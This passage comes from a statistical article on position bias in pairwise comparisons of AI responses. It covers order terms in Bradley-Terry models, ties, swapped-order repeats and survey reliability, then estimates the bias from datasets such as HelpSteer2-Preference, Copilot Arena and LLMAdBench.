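2L = 0.94 + 1.99 = 2.93, so L = 1.47

The heavier bottle therefore has a clear lead, but going first makes either bottle seem lighter. Without the order term, a lead of 1.47 would give the heavier bottle an 81% chance of being judged heavier. It was actually judged heavier 72% of the time when it came first and 88% of the time when it came second.

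For this pair, D is −16 points. The same g would give a D of about −26 points for two equally heavy bottles, but only about −5 for a pair with a lead of 3. So D may differ between sets of pairs even if the order term is identical.

One pair is not much evidence. If all 100 choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval for g would run from about −1.05 to 0.00. They were not quite independent, because the same 50 people judged both orders. The model also has two unknowns and fits the two counts perfectly, so these counts can't be used to test whether the model is right.

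With more items, software finds the scores and the value of g that make the observed choices most probable. Butler and Whelan explain that, at these values, the model's expected number of wins matches the actual number for each item and for the first position as a whole. CRAN's *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes a standard package that can include an order effect, called "home advantage" in its documentation.

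In the audio study, Wickelmaier estimated an order factor of 1.36 in favor of the second sound, which is a g of −0.30. With this order effect, the first of two equally enveloping sounds would win about 42% of the time. This is further from 50% than the first sound's overall win rate of 45% because many of the actual pairs were lopsided. The model also gave stronger evidence of an order effect, with a chi-square statistic of 16.4, compared with 11.1 for a simple test against 50%.

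The order term can also correct for some unbalanced designs. In the example of the strong, middling and weak models, the log-odds that the first model wins are 1, 1 and −2. When these are added, the models' scores cancel, so the sum must equal 3g. The sum is zero, so g is zero, which correctly indicates no position bias.

This approach assumes that g is the same for every pair and every rater, and that the Bradley-Terry scores describe the items well. The model did not fit the audio data adequately. Wickelmaier improved the fit by accounting for whether a format placed instruments behind the listener, and the order factor barely changed. Butler and Whelan describe another extension that gives each item one score for first position and another for second. It might show, for example, that long responses lose more than short ones by coming second, but it doubles the number of scores to estimate.

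Sometimes there is no finite estimate. None of the 19 listeners who heard stereo before matrix upmixing chose it, so fitting the model to that pair by hand would require the logarithm of zero. The same problem occurs in larger datasets if one group of items wins every comparison with the rest. Mattos and Ramos use a Bayesian version of the model, which assumes from the start that extreme scores are unlikely and so still gives a finite estimate.

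### Ties

The simplest way to handle ties is to drop them. Another way is to count each tie as half a win for both responses. According to Butler and Whelan, half-wins can work well for estimating scores, though they break the model's assumption that every comparison has one winner. Cattelan compared half-wins with a model that treats "no preference" as a separate answer, using 303 students' choices among six universities. The two methods gave very similar scores, but Cattelan warns that the scores may differ when ties are common.

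Half-wins do make position bias look smaller. Davidson proposed a model in 1970 that gives ties a probability of their own, and later work combined it with the order term. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, sets out a version in which each outcome has a weight:

- first wins: exp(s_first + g/2)
- second wins: exp(s_second − g/2)
- tie: ν × exp((s_first + s_second)/2)

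The probability of an outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three. The parameter ν controls how common ties are, and ties are most likely when the two scores are close. Among comparisons that don't end in a tie, the log-odds that the first response wins are still s_first − s_second + g.

When two responses are equally good, g is 0.2, and ν is 0.5, the first wins 44% of comparisons, the second wins 36%, and 20% are ties. The first-pick share is 55% if ties are excluded and 54% if each tie counts as half a win. Researchers who compare studies therefore need to know how each one counted ties.

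### When the effect depends on quality

A constant g can't capture a bias that reverses with quality. Glickman's model can, although he developed it for chess, where White moves first and has a small advantage. It replaces the constant with a value that rises or falls with the average strength of the two players. In a simplified form:

g = a + b × (average score of the pair)

Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Open chess tournaments of 2006 to 2019. In decisive games between evenly matched players, White won an estimated 54.5% when both players were of average strength and 55.4% when both were strong, with scores two units higher.

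The evidence for that increase is weak. Its 95% interval ran from 0.000 to 0.074 in Glickman's units, so the data are compatible with little or no increase. The full model had the best fit statistic, but a model with no advantage for White did better on the same statistic than one with a constant advantage. That is hard to reconcile with Glickman's estimate of White's advantage, which was well above zero. There was stronger evidence that ties were much more common between strong players.

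For AI responses, a negative b could describe the pattern that Englund and Hellström found for pleasant and unpleasant words. If a is 0 and b is −0.2, the first response would win 45% of the time when both responses score 1, and 55% of the time when both score −1. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the first response would win 50% of the time overall, so a constant g would be zero.

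Estimating b is harder for responses than for chess players. Scores have to be comparable across pairs, but people rarely compare answers to different questions, such as one about wine stains and one about tax law. Separate quality ratings for each response could provide a common scale.

### Raters with opposite biases

Differences between raters can cancel out in the same way. For example, 20 raters might each make 100 comparisons with the responses in random order. If ten of them choose the first response 60% of the time and the other ten choose it 40% of the time, the overall first-pick share is 50%, and neither the simple test nor a single order term would detect these biases.

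The spread of the raters' individual shares would reveal the position bias. The standard deviation of the 20 shares would be about 5 points by chance if nobody had a position bias, and about 11 with these two groups. This check doesn't require repeated pairs, but it needs many comparisons from each rater. Detecting one person's 60% lean with 80% power takes 196 decided comparisons, according to the formula above.

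A model can also give each rater a separate order term. Liu and colleagues do this for AI judges, which can make thousands of comparisons. For people who make only a few dozen each, it is more practical to estimate how much the order terms vary across the group. The rater effects in Mattos and Ramos's basic model allow for disagreement about the items but not for differences in position bias between raters.

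Different kinds of item can also have opposite biases that largely cancel out in the overall counts. Hunt reports a 1972 review by Penny, Hunt and Twyman of 463 consumer product tests. The first product led by at least two percentage points in 145 tests and the second in 165, with little difference in the other 153. Among the 247 food tests, however, the second product led in 115 and the first in only 60. Subtracting these from the totals shows that the first product led in 85 tests of household products and toiletries, and the second in 50. The review did not report sample sizes, and chance could easily produce a two-point gap in a single test, but it would rarely produce such uneven counts in both categories if order had no effect.

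## What does showing the same pair again in swapped order reveal?

Researchers can also measure position bias with a swapped-order repeat, in which a rater later judges the same pair again with the left and right responses switched.

### The four outcomes

Suppose 1,000 raters judge the two wine-stain answers in both layouts, half starting with X on the left and half with Y on the left. In this invented example, X again wins 60% of the time on the left and 50% on the right.

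| Choice when X is on the left | Choice when X is on the right | Raters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 430 | Same response twice |
| Y | Y | 330 | Same response twice |
| X | Y | 170 | Left position twice |
| Y | X | 70 | Right position twice |

The raters chose the same response twice in 76% of cases and the same side twice in the other 24%. Many of the raters who chose the same side twice may have no position bias, because someone who prefers X and once clicks Y by accident also ends up in one of the last two rows. Such accidents are equally likely to land in either row, so they cancel when one row is subtracted from the other. This gives D = 17% − 7% = 10 points.

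We can see why this always works by giving each rater a score of 1 for choosing the left position twice, −1 for choosing the right position twice, and 0 for choosing the same response twice. This score equals the rater's number of votes for X on the left (0 or 1) minus the number for X on the right, so its average over all raters is p1 − p2, or D. This holds even if a rater's second answer depends on the first, and also when the average covers many different pairs.

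Starting half the raters in each layout matters because people may change their minds. If everyone began with X on the left and some came to prefer Y on a second reading, they would choose the left response both times, and their change of opinion would look like position bias.

The agreement rate alone limits D. If raters choose the same response in both orders 76% of the time, D can't be larger than 24 points in either direction, because they choose the same side twice only 24% of the time.

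### Leans that cancel out

D is still a net figure. The 70 raters who chose the right position twice may include some who favor that position and others who were merely inconsistent. To separate the two, a researcher can show some pairs again without swapping the sides. Ordinary inconsistency lowers agreement equally on both types of repeat, but favoring one side lowers it more when the sides are swapped.

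Take a single rater and a single pair, and let p1 and p2 be that rater's own chances of choosing X on the left and on the right. Assume that, given these chances, the two answers are independent, so the rater isn't copying a remembered choice. On a swapped repeat, the chance of choosing the same response twice is:

A_swapped = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

On an unswapped repeat, X is on the left both times or on the right both times. If these layouts are equally common, the chance is:

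A_same = ½[p1² + (1 − p1)²] + ½[p2² + (1 − p2)²]

Subtracting the swapped figure from the unswapped one leaves two identical squares:

A_same − A_swapped = ½(p1 − p2)² + ½(p1 − p2)² = D²

Across many raters and pairs, the agreement gap is therefore the average of D². Because squares can't be negative, leans in opposite directions both add to the gap instead of canceling.

For example, suppose X and Y are equally good. Half the raters choose the left response 58% of the time, a D of 16 points, and the other half choose it 42% of the time, a D of −16 points. The first-pick share is 50% and the average D is zero. On unswapped repeats, each rater picks the same response again 51.3% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). On swapped repeats, they do so 48.7% of the time (2 × 0.58 × 0.42). The gap is 0.0256, or about 2.6 points, and its square root is 0.16, the size of each rater's D.

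A small gap can thus come from large leans or from leans that vary between pairs. A rater who leans right on good responses and left on bad ones, like the students who compared pleasant and unpleasant words, could still pick the first response exactly 50% of the time. Those leans would show up in the agreement gap but not in the spread of first-pick shares.

### Reliability in political surveys

Political scientists have collected thousands of swapped repeats in conjoint experiments, where people choose between two profiles, such as two candidates or two housing developments. The profiles usually appear as columns in a table, with randomly chosen attributes. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reran eight published experiments with 3,289 people in the United States. Each person took part in two of the experiments,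 making five comparisons in each and then a sixth that repeated the first with the columns swapped. With 12 related surveys, the project had 9,472 respondents in total.

On average, people chose the same profile both times in 77% of the repeats, ranging from 73.0% to 80.7% across the eight experiments. Clayton and colleagues attribute the disagreements to response error, where the recorded choice doesn't match the person's preference, and they found little evidence that inattention explains it. Their term for this error, "swapping error," refers to the swapped answer, not to swapped columns.

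If each choice has a probability τ of being wrong, two choices agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

Solving for τ gives:

τ = [1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2

If people choose the same response 77% of the time when a pair is repeated in swapped order, this implies that about 13% of choices are wrong. Researchers can correct a win rate for this error rate, τ, by subtracting τ and dividing by 1 − 2τ, which turns an observed 60% into about 64%. projoint's *Correct Measurement-Error Bias* describes software that makes these adjustments using one repeated comparison per person.

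The formula assumes that errors on the two showings are independent and that everyone has the same error rate, τ. But consistency varies between people. In a survey about news articles, agreement was about 65% among people aged 18 to 24 and about 86% among those 55 and over. If half of a group makes errors 5% of the time and the other half 25%, the true average error rate is 15%, but the formula gives 13.6%. Clayton and colleagues recommend estimating agreement separately for each subgroup that a researcher wants to compare.

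They also note that any order effect becomes part of their error rate. A rater who always picks the left column has a swapped agreement of zero, which no value of τ can produce. Smaller leans hardly change the estimate. If D were 10 points for everyone, swapping the columns would lower agreement by one point, for instance from 78% to 77%, and raise the estimate of τ from 12.6% to 13.3%.

An agreement rate of 77% is therefore a poor guide to position bias. Clayton and colleagues don't report how many people chose the left column both times and how many chose the right, so the average is consistent with any D from −23 to 23 points.

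It is also debatable whether these inconsistencies are errors. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) found that an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer when they saw the same question again, across 53 surveys that mostly used the same type of comparison. They argue that much of this comes from natural variation in how people decide. In one survey, they told people that Candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice in each of four races. Voting for A every time was the best strategy, but 45% of people split their votes.

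Someone who always prefers X but picks the other response by mistake 15% of the time gives the same pattern of answers as someone who simply chooses X 85% of the time. The correction formula would raise both win rates to 100%, which correctly describes the first person's preference but poorly predicts what the second person will choose next time.

### Did swapping the columns lower agreement?

Clayton and colleagues had two main reasons for swapping the columns. They wanted to prevent people from repeating an earlier answer by reflex, and they thought some people might favor a particular side or label. To see whether swapping made a difference, they ran three surveys in which chance determined whether the columns changed places on the repeat. The percentages on a chart in their appendix appear to pair up like this:

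| Survey | Agreement, swapped | Agreement, unswapped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, online volunteers | 86.5% | 89.0% | 2.5 points |
| Housing, paid participants | 83.3% | 86.1% | 2.8 points |
| Candidates, paid participants | 83.5% | 85.8% | 2.3 points |

The paper and its appendix contradict each other about whether agreement was higher or lower without the swap. According to a footnote in the main paper, it was slightly lower in two of the three surveys. In the appendix, Clayton and colleagues write that it was slightly higher on average. The percentages support the appendix, at least when paired as in the table. The volunteers' average of about 88% also matches the appendix's overall figure for that survey.

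The figures for paid participants are harder to reconcile, because another table in the appendix gives overall agreement rates of only 61% and 62% for those two surveys. That table has at least one mistake, since it lists 72% agreement for the eight replications combined but 56% and 63% for the two groups that make up the total. The chart may therefore be more reliable, but confirming this would require the underlying data.

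Clayton and colleagues conclude that the gaps are too small to matter for their corrections. That is reasonable for the error rate, but the gaps could still reflect considerable position bias. If the two answers are independent, a gap of 2.5 points corresponds to a typical lean of about 16 points, since the square root of 0.025 is 0.158. These leans could all favor the same position or cancel out.

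That figure is uncertain because each survey had a few hundred people judge eight pairs twice, which leaves a margin of error of two points or more on each gap. Memory could also produce a gap, because people may recognize a pair more easily when its layout hasn't changed. With agreement at about 85%, a gap of 2.5 points would appear without any position bias if only one person in six recognized the unswapped repeat and copied their old answer.

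Clayton and colleagues also used the random attributes in the eight replications to test whether a profile's column affects people's choices. From smallest to largest, the p-values were 0.001, 0.002, 0.002, 0.016, 0.034, 0.050, 0.140 and 0.275. Five are clearly below 0.05, whereas eight studies with no order effect would produce 0.4 such results on average. So the side a profile appeared on probably mattered in most of these experiments. The p-values don't show which side people favored or by how much, although the appendix describes the implied effects as similar in size to those on the chart.

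### Memory and spacing

Raters who recognize a pair may repeat their earlier choice to seem consistent. If a fifth of raters do this regardless of layout, a true D of 10 points will be measured as 8. A researcher can check for this by calculating D from the first showings alone, which memory can't affect, and comparing raters who started in opposite layouts.

None of the 9,472 people in Clayton and colleagues' surveys reported noticing a repeat, but most were not specifically prompted to mention one. The best evidence comes from 134 people who explained their final choice in writing and said whether anything had given them second thoughts. None of them wrote that they had seen the pair before. Clayton and colleagues also tested whether earlier comparisons affected later ones and cite the largest p-value from those tests, 0.18, as a sign that nothing carried over. The smallest p-value would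 be more informative, since a single low value could indicate carryover.

Jenke and King asked 106 people whether they had seen two candidates before. In their appendix, they report that people who claimed to remember the candidates were no better at recalling their earlier choice than people who didn't. In another survey, choices were about equally consistent whether zero, one, two or three other comparisons separated the two showings. But that survey had only 208 people in four groups, so it could easily have missed a difference of 10 points.

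Written responses may be easier to remember than tables of randomly chosen attributes. A rater could remember a joke or an obvious mistake in an answer about wine stains for much longer than a candidate's position on taxes. Three comparisons may therefore not be enough of a break before showing the same pair of AI responses again.

Jenke and King point out that during a longer break people may learn something that changes their opinion, and that those who return for a second session may be more consistent than those who drop out. Among the volunteers who judged housing developments, agreement was 88% within one session but 79% after two weeks. Fading memory and real changes of opinion could each explain some of that drop. The figures also come from different numbers of people, 885 for the single session and 361 after two weeks.

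When measuring D, a rater's change of opinion between showings does less harm than their memory of the first showing. Changes of opinion add noise, but they don't favor either side if half the raters started in each layout. Repeating a pair later in the same session, after a few dozen others, may be a sensible compromise.

### How many repeats to collect

With 77% agreement, only 23% of swapped repeats have a score of 1 or −1, and the rest score zero. The standard error of D is then about √(0.23/m), where m is the number of swapped repeats. For an 80% chance of detecting a bias, D has to be 2.80 standard errors from zero, so:

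m = 2.80² × 0.23/D² ≈ 1.8/D²

| Goal | Repeats needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a D of 10 points | about 180 swapped |
| Detect a D of 6 points | about 500 swapped |
| Estimate swapped agreement to within 5 points | about 270 swapped |
| Detect a 2.6-point agreement gap | about 4,200 swapped and 4,200 unswapped |

Detecting a D of 10 points from the first-pick share takes about 785 comparisons. The 180 swapped repeats take only 360 judgments in total, because each rater's own preference for X or Y cancels out. If the first 180 judgments are already in a dataset, the researcher pays for only 180 more. These numbers assume that the repeats are independent, so it is better to collect a few from each of many raters.

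Repeating a few pairs in swapped order can add little work. Clayton and colleagues' experiments added one repeat to every five comparisons, but if 100 raters make 50 comparisons each, two repeats per rater would provide 200 repeats and add only 4% to the work. Clayton and colleagues always repeated the first comparison, but a pair chosen at random from the first half of the session would be more typical of a rater's work.

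They also estimated agreement without any repeats. They measured how often people made matching choices in comparisons that shared more and more attributes, then extended the trend to comparisons with identical attributes. In all eight replications, the estimate was close to the agreement rate from actual repeats. But written responses have no fixed list of attributes to match, and the method wouldn't reveal D in any case.

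Finding opposite leans from the agreement gap takes much more data. When raters consistently favor one side, comparing their individual first-pick shares needs less data. With leans of 16 points in each direction, 20 raters who make 100 comparisons each would usually be enough. The agreement gap is more useful for leans that change from pair to pair, but few projects could collect more than 8,000 repeats.

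Showing a rater the same pair three times would provide both a swapped and an unswapped repeat. In a survey of 776 people, Jenke and King showed a pair a third time only to those who had changed their answer, and told them about the inconsistency first. That is a good way to find out why people change their minds, but for measuring position bias, raters shouldn't know that they are seeing a repeat.

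### Repeats in AI preference data

Swapped repeats seem to be rare in studies where people compare AI responses. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* criticizes most surveys of preferences in AI research for asking each question only once, which makes it impossible to tell whether people would give the same answers again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is one exception. Its ten returning participants preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 repeated comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally rated one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better." Because of the lower figure, the researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences. With so few comparisons, chance could explain the 15-point difference. The researchers don't report swapping the sides in the repeats, so the results can't be used to estimate position bias.

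Other studies place the responses at random but don't report repeating any pairs. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. That suggests an average D close to zero, but it doesn't rule out opposite leans that cancel out. *SIPO* (2025), which studies diffusion models for generating images and videos, discarded answers from raters who chose the same side in almost every comparison. This filter would catch someone who always clicks left, but not someone who chooses the left side 58% of the time.

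Researchers test AI judges in both orders more often than human judges. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) measured how often AI models picked the better of two speech recordings when it came first and when it came second. SpeechJudge's accuracy averaged about 29 points lower when the better recording came first, a strong lean toward the second recording. Another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, consistently leaned toward the first.

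Agreement rates from these tests are hard to interpret when ties are possible. *mimeo* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict after a swap on 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the question and the experiment, but warns against treating 50% as the chance level. A judge that randomly chose X 40% of the time, Y 40% of the time and a tie 20% of the time would agree with itself on only 36% of pairs. The same caution applies when people can answer "about the same," as they could in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

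Human raters may remember their first answer, so repeating a pair with them takes more planning. An AI judge can compare the swapped pair in a new session, with no record of its earlier answer.

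## How large is the bias when people compare AI responses?

Researchers rarely show people the same pair of AI responses twice, so most evidence about the size of the bias comes from first-pick shares. The shares below run from about 47% to 86%, which would put D between −7 and 72 points. The lowest share comes from annotators whose task was to compare chatbot answers, and the highest comes from programmers who accepted code with a keystroke while writing their own.

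### A small lean toward the second response

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of human judgments that Nvidia released for training reward models. Scale AI, an annotation company, gave each prompt and its two responses to three to five annotators. They first rated each response on a five-point scale for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose one of six preferences, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better." They could mark both responses as invalid but could not choose a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look harder for small differences.

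For each task, the researchers averaged the three preferences closest to one another and rounded the result. They dropped about 10% of tasks because even those three were far apart. In the roughly 9,100 tasks that remained, Response 2 won 41.6%, Response 1 won 36.5%, and 22% showed no preference. Response 1 therefore won 46.7% of the 7,118 tasks with a winner. The standard error is about 0.6 points, so this share is 5.5 standard errors below an even split, which makes chance an implausible explanation.

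If the responses in the two slots were equally good on average, D would be about −6.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −9 to −4. The uncertainty is larger if the same annotators worked on many of the tasks. Each result is also a majority vote of three people, which can magnify a bias they share. If three raters each chose the second of two equal responses 52% of the time, the majority would choose it 53% of the time.

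Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have favored the response they saw later because it made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the responses in the second slot. The totals for the two slots can't distinguish between these explanations.

A modest imbalance in how often each model appears first would be enough to create an apparent position bias. Suppose the better model in each pair wins 70% of the time, whether it appears first or second. If it appeared second in 58% of tasks instead of 50%, the first response would win 46.8% of the time even without any position bias.

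Annotators rated Response 2 as more helpful in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%, so the first response had the higher rating in 46.3% of the tasks in which the ratings differed. We can't use these ratings to tell whether the difference comes from quality or position. A real difference in quality would appear in both the ratings and the preferences, but so would a position effect, because annotators gave both within the same task.

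The strength of the preferences is a better clue. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Strength of preference | Response 1 won | Response 2 won | First-pick share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 14.8% | 18.5% | 44.4% |
| Better or much better | 21.7% | 23.1% | 48.4% |
| All decided tasks | 36.5% | 41.6% | 46.7% |

The lean toward the second response is mostly in the slight preferences, as one would expect if position decided close calls. If it arose because stronger models came second more often, it should be at least as large among the stronger preferences, since those models should have won many tasks by a wide margin. The lack of a tie option could have added to the lean among slight preferences, because annotators who saw no difference still had to choose. The pattern doesn't rule out that stronger models came second more often, because one model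 can be consistently slightly better than another without ever being much better.

There is also some reason to doubt the recency explanation. In *Human–AI collaboration*, the second agent's advantage disappeared when people completed a questionnaire before choosing. Rating both responses before choosing may have had a similar effect here.

A better test would compare how often the same model wins in each slot. An analyst who knows which model wrote each response could do this without new annotations, by fitting a Bradley-Terry model with one score per model and a term for presentation order.

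### Opposite leans in a larger dataset

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up with 40,476 tasks, responses from 17 models and more than 6,400 annotators. It summarizes the lean as the average preference on a scale from −3 to 3, where a positive number favors Response 2. The last column shows each average divided by its standard error, assuming that the tasks are independent.

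| Type of task | Tasks | Average preference | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.030 | 2.0 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.023 | 0.8 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | −6.3 |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | 0.042 | 2.2 |
| All | 40,476 | −0.003 | −0.3 |

The overall average is almost exactly zero only because the code tasks offset the others. Raters favored Response 1 on the code tasks about twice as strongly as they favored Response 2 on the 2024 tasks, where the average was 0.065.

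Position might affect the code tasks differently because their annotators had worked in software engineering and the responses were longer, at about 2,100 characters compared with 1,700 overall. But the placement of the models could again explain the lean. If models built for programming, such as Codestral, came first more often than second, preferences on the code tasks would lean toward Response 1 even if the annotators ignored position. The researchers mention both possibilities and consider the lean small, since even the average for code is only 7% of the standard deviation of the preferences.

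### Code suggestions and the Tab key

Chi and colleagues found a far larger position bias in Copilot Arena, where two code suggestions appear one above the other. Programmers accepted the top suggestion 86% of the time and the bottom one 14%, so D is 72 points. Because the order was random, differences in model quality can't explain the result.

The position effect is much larger than the differences between the models. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the best of the ten models scored 0.07 and the worst −0.15. This gap of 0.22 means the best model would beat the worst 55% of the time. The top position's 86% share corresponds to an order term of about 1.8. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the researchers estimated the scores without an order term, which makes the models look closer together than they are.

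In a 2024 blog post, Arena reported that people chose the top suggestion in 82% of more than 10,000 comparisons. The later paper has 11,604 votes, but these can't be the older comparisons with newer ones added, because the top suggestion would have had to gain almost 1,800 votes from only 1,600 new ones. The two percentages must come from different selections of votes, so they don't show that the bias grew over time.

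The blog post also gives separate figures for two models:

| Model | Chosen when on top | Chosen when at the bottom | Position effect (D) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 23.4% | 63 points | 55% |
| Gemini Flash | 85.0% | 12.8% | 72 points | 49% |

Sonnet and Gemini Flash did almost equally well when their responses appeared on top, but programmers chose Sonnet's nearly twice as often as Gemini Flash's when they appeared at the bottom. With nine models and more than 10,000 comparisons, each model would have appeared about 1,100 times in each position, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

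Arena had no explanation for it. Programmers may have accepted the top suggestion by default unless the bottom one looked especially good. A model's quality would then matter little when its suggestion was on top and much more when it was at the bottom. A constant order term can't describe this pattern, because it would make Sonnet's lead in log-odds about the same in both positions. The actual lead is 0.14 on top and 0.73 at the bottom.

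### Why did programmers choose the top suggestion?

The simplest explanation is that the top suggestion has the easier key, Tab instead of Shift+Tab. Chi and colleagues doubt that people pressed Tab by reflex, because the median time before accepting the top suggestion was 6 seconds. It was 9 seconds for the bottom suggestion.

Six seconds is too long for a reflex, but people may not have read both suggestions in that time. They may have read one short piece of code and decided it was good enough. Half of the choices of the top suggestion were faster than that, and people may have spent some of the time thinking about the program instead of reading.

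The researchers then checked whether people took longer to choose when the two suggestions were more alike. People who chose the bottom one did, as one would expect if they were comparing the two closely, but the researchers found no such trend among people who chose the top one. This suggests that many programmers accepted the top suggestion without comparing it carefully with the one below.

Stopping early could create a large bias even if nobody preferred the top position. Suppose that each suggestion has a 10% chance of being useful, and that programmers accept the top one whenever it is useful. When it isn't, one in five looks at the bottom one and accepts it if it is useful, while the rest carry on typing. Out of 1,000 pairs, programmers accept 100 top suggestions. In the other 900, they look at the bottom suggestion 180 times and accept it 18 times. The top suggestion therefore gets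 100 of the 118 acceptances, or 85%. If everyone looked at the bottom one when the top one wasn't useful, the top suggestion would get only 53%.

The bias in this invented example comes from the suggestions people don't read, and from Copilot Arena recording a vote only when someone accepts a suggestion. Nobody misjudges the code they do read. Comparisons without a vote must be common, since the tool served more than 4.5 million suggestions and recorded 11,604 votes. A paid annotator who has to choose a winner every time can't leave a comparison unrecorded.

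Early stopping doesn't explain everything, however. It would make Sonnet's advantage over Gemini Flash show up about equally whether Sonnet's response was on top or at the bottom, but Arena found otherwise. Several causes probably contributed to the 86%, and the published figures aren't enough to work out how much each contributed.

An experiment could swap the two keys for a random half of users. Any advantage that moved to the bottom suggestion would be due to the key. Recording which suggestions users had looked at would help measure early stopping. Pairs of identical suggestions could also help, but Copilot Arena shows only one copy when both models write the same code.

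Copilot Arena also lets programmers highlight code and request a change to it. According to another blog post by Arena, the two proposed edits appear in left and right panels, again in random order. The first leaderboard for these edits used more than 3,000 votes. If the left panel won far less than 86% of them, this would suggest that the stacked layout or its keys matter. But programmers may also read edits more carefully because they have to request them, whereas suggestions appear automatically.

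### Almost no lean in a side-by-side test

The best evidence from responses shown side by side comes from *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of advertising in chatbots. Annotators compared pairs of responses that contained the same answer and an ad for the same product, but with the ad in different places. The software randomly assigned the two versions to left and right. For each pair, annotators answered six questions, including which version read more smoothly and which they preferred overall, and they could answer "tie" to any of them.

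The left version won 50.8% of the decided judgments when the ads carried a "sponsored" label and 50.9% when they had no label. D is therefore 1.6 points with the label and 1.8 without it, and both figures are compatible with no bias. If the shares are averages over annotators, the 95% confidence interval for D runs from about −2 to 5 points with the label and from about −3 to 7 without it.

These intervals are based on the annotator counts in one of the paper's tables, 32 and 30, but elsewhere the paper gives the number as 12. With 12 people, the first interval would run from about −5 to 8 points. In either case, the study rules out a bias close to the one in Copilot Arena, but not one of the size found in HelpSteer2-Preference, particularly since the direction of the bias could differ between the two screens.

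Annotators who lean in opposite directions could still cancel out in the averages. The standard deviation of the annotators' individual shares was 5.3 points with labels and 6.4 points without. A typical annotator judged 49 pairs and gave six answers about each. If there were no ties, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points if the six answers were independent and about 7 if they always matched. Both observed values fall between these figures, so they don't show whether individual annotators had a lean.

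Two features of the study may have kept the bias small. Annotators had to say which version placed the ad earlier and copy out the ad's text, and the researchers replaced the answers of anyone who failed these checks. Annotators could also choose a tie, which may have helped because two versions of the same answer are often hard to tell apart. The annotators were students and researchers, so paid crowdworkers might behave differently.

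### What could public votes show?

Public voting sites could provide more precise estimates. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government site where visitors write a prompt, see two anonymous answers side by side and vote for the one they prefer. The site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. If all of them were independent and decided, researchers could use them to detect a D of less than one point. But the site doesn't require accounts, so it is hard to tell how many votes came from the same person.

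Sites with fewer votes can detect only larger biases. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people compared chatbots that AI agents had trained. The answers appeared side by side, and each of the two rounds produced about 1,000 decisive votes. With that many votes, there is an 80% chance of detecting a D of about 9 points, so a round could easily miss a bias the size of the one in HelpSteer2-Preference.

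In the first round of Huang and colleagues' study, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Some of that advantage may reflect better content, since longer answers can be more complete. But 72% is much further from an even split than the position shares in HelpSteer2-Preference or LLMAdBench, so position may have a small influence compared with length when people judge chatbot answers side by side.

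### A 50% share that contains no information

The share of comparisons in which raters chose the first response measures position bias only if "first" means the position the rater saw. It does not if researchers shuffled the responses in the dataset after the raters chose.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* combines human preferences from Community Alignment, PRISM and a set of Chatbot Arena votes, then randomly labels one response in each pair A and the other B. After this step, the human choice was Response B almost exactly 50% of the time. Because the labels were random, this figure doesn't show whether people favored a position when they compared the responses.

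It is easy to read that result as a sign that D was close to zero, especially since the paper describes Response B as the second response shown. But the new labels are unrelated to what people saw. Suppose everyone had originally chosen the left response 86% of the time. After the shuffle, half of the left responses become B and win 86% of their comparisons. The other half of the Bs come from the right and win 14%. Together they win:

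0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.50

After the shuffle, the expected share would be 50% whatever the original bias, even if people had always chosen the left response. With 27,734 pairs, the share would usually fall between 49.4% and 50.6% by chance. The figure confirms that the shuffle worked, but it is not evidence about position bias in any of the three collections.

The AI judges in the same paper, by contrast, made their choices after the shuffle, so when they chose Response B more than half the time, they were favoring a position in the prompt they received.

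Measuring the human bias requires knowing where each response originally appeared on the screen, which analysts can recover from Chatbot Arena's public log.

### Comparing the results

The table converts each first-pick share into D. For HelpSteer2-Preference, this is valid only if the two slots held equally good responses.

| Dataset | Layout | Raters | Order | First-pick share | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
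| Copilot Arena, 2025 paper | Top and bottom | 1,642 programmers using the tool | Random | 86% | 72 points |
| Copilot Arena, 2024 blog post | Top and bottom | 833 programmers using the tool | Random | 82% | 64 points |
| LLMAdBench, labeled ads | Left and right | Students and researchers | Random | 50.8% | 1.6 points |
| LLMAdBench, unlabeled ads | Left and right | Students and researchers | Random | 50.9% | 1.8 points |
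| HelpSteer2-Preference | Response 1 and Response 2 | Scale AI annotators, three per task | Models possibly uneven between slots | 46.7% | −6.5 points, or none if the models explain it |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Response 1 and Response 2 | More than 6,400 annotators | Models possibly uneven between slots | Average preference only | Toward Response 1 for code, slightly toward Response 2 for other tasks |
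| *Automated Concept Discovery* | Original positions lost | People in three earlier datasets | Shuffled after people had chosen | 50% | Unknown |

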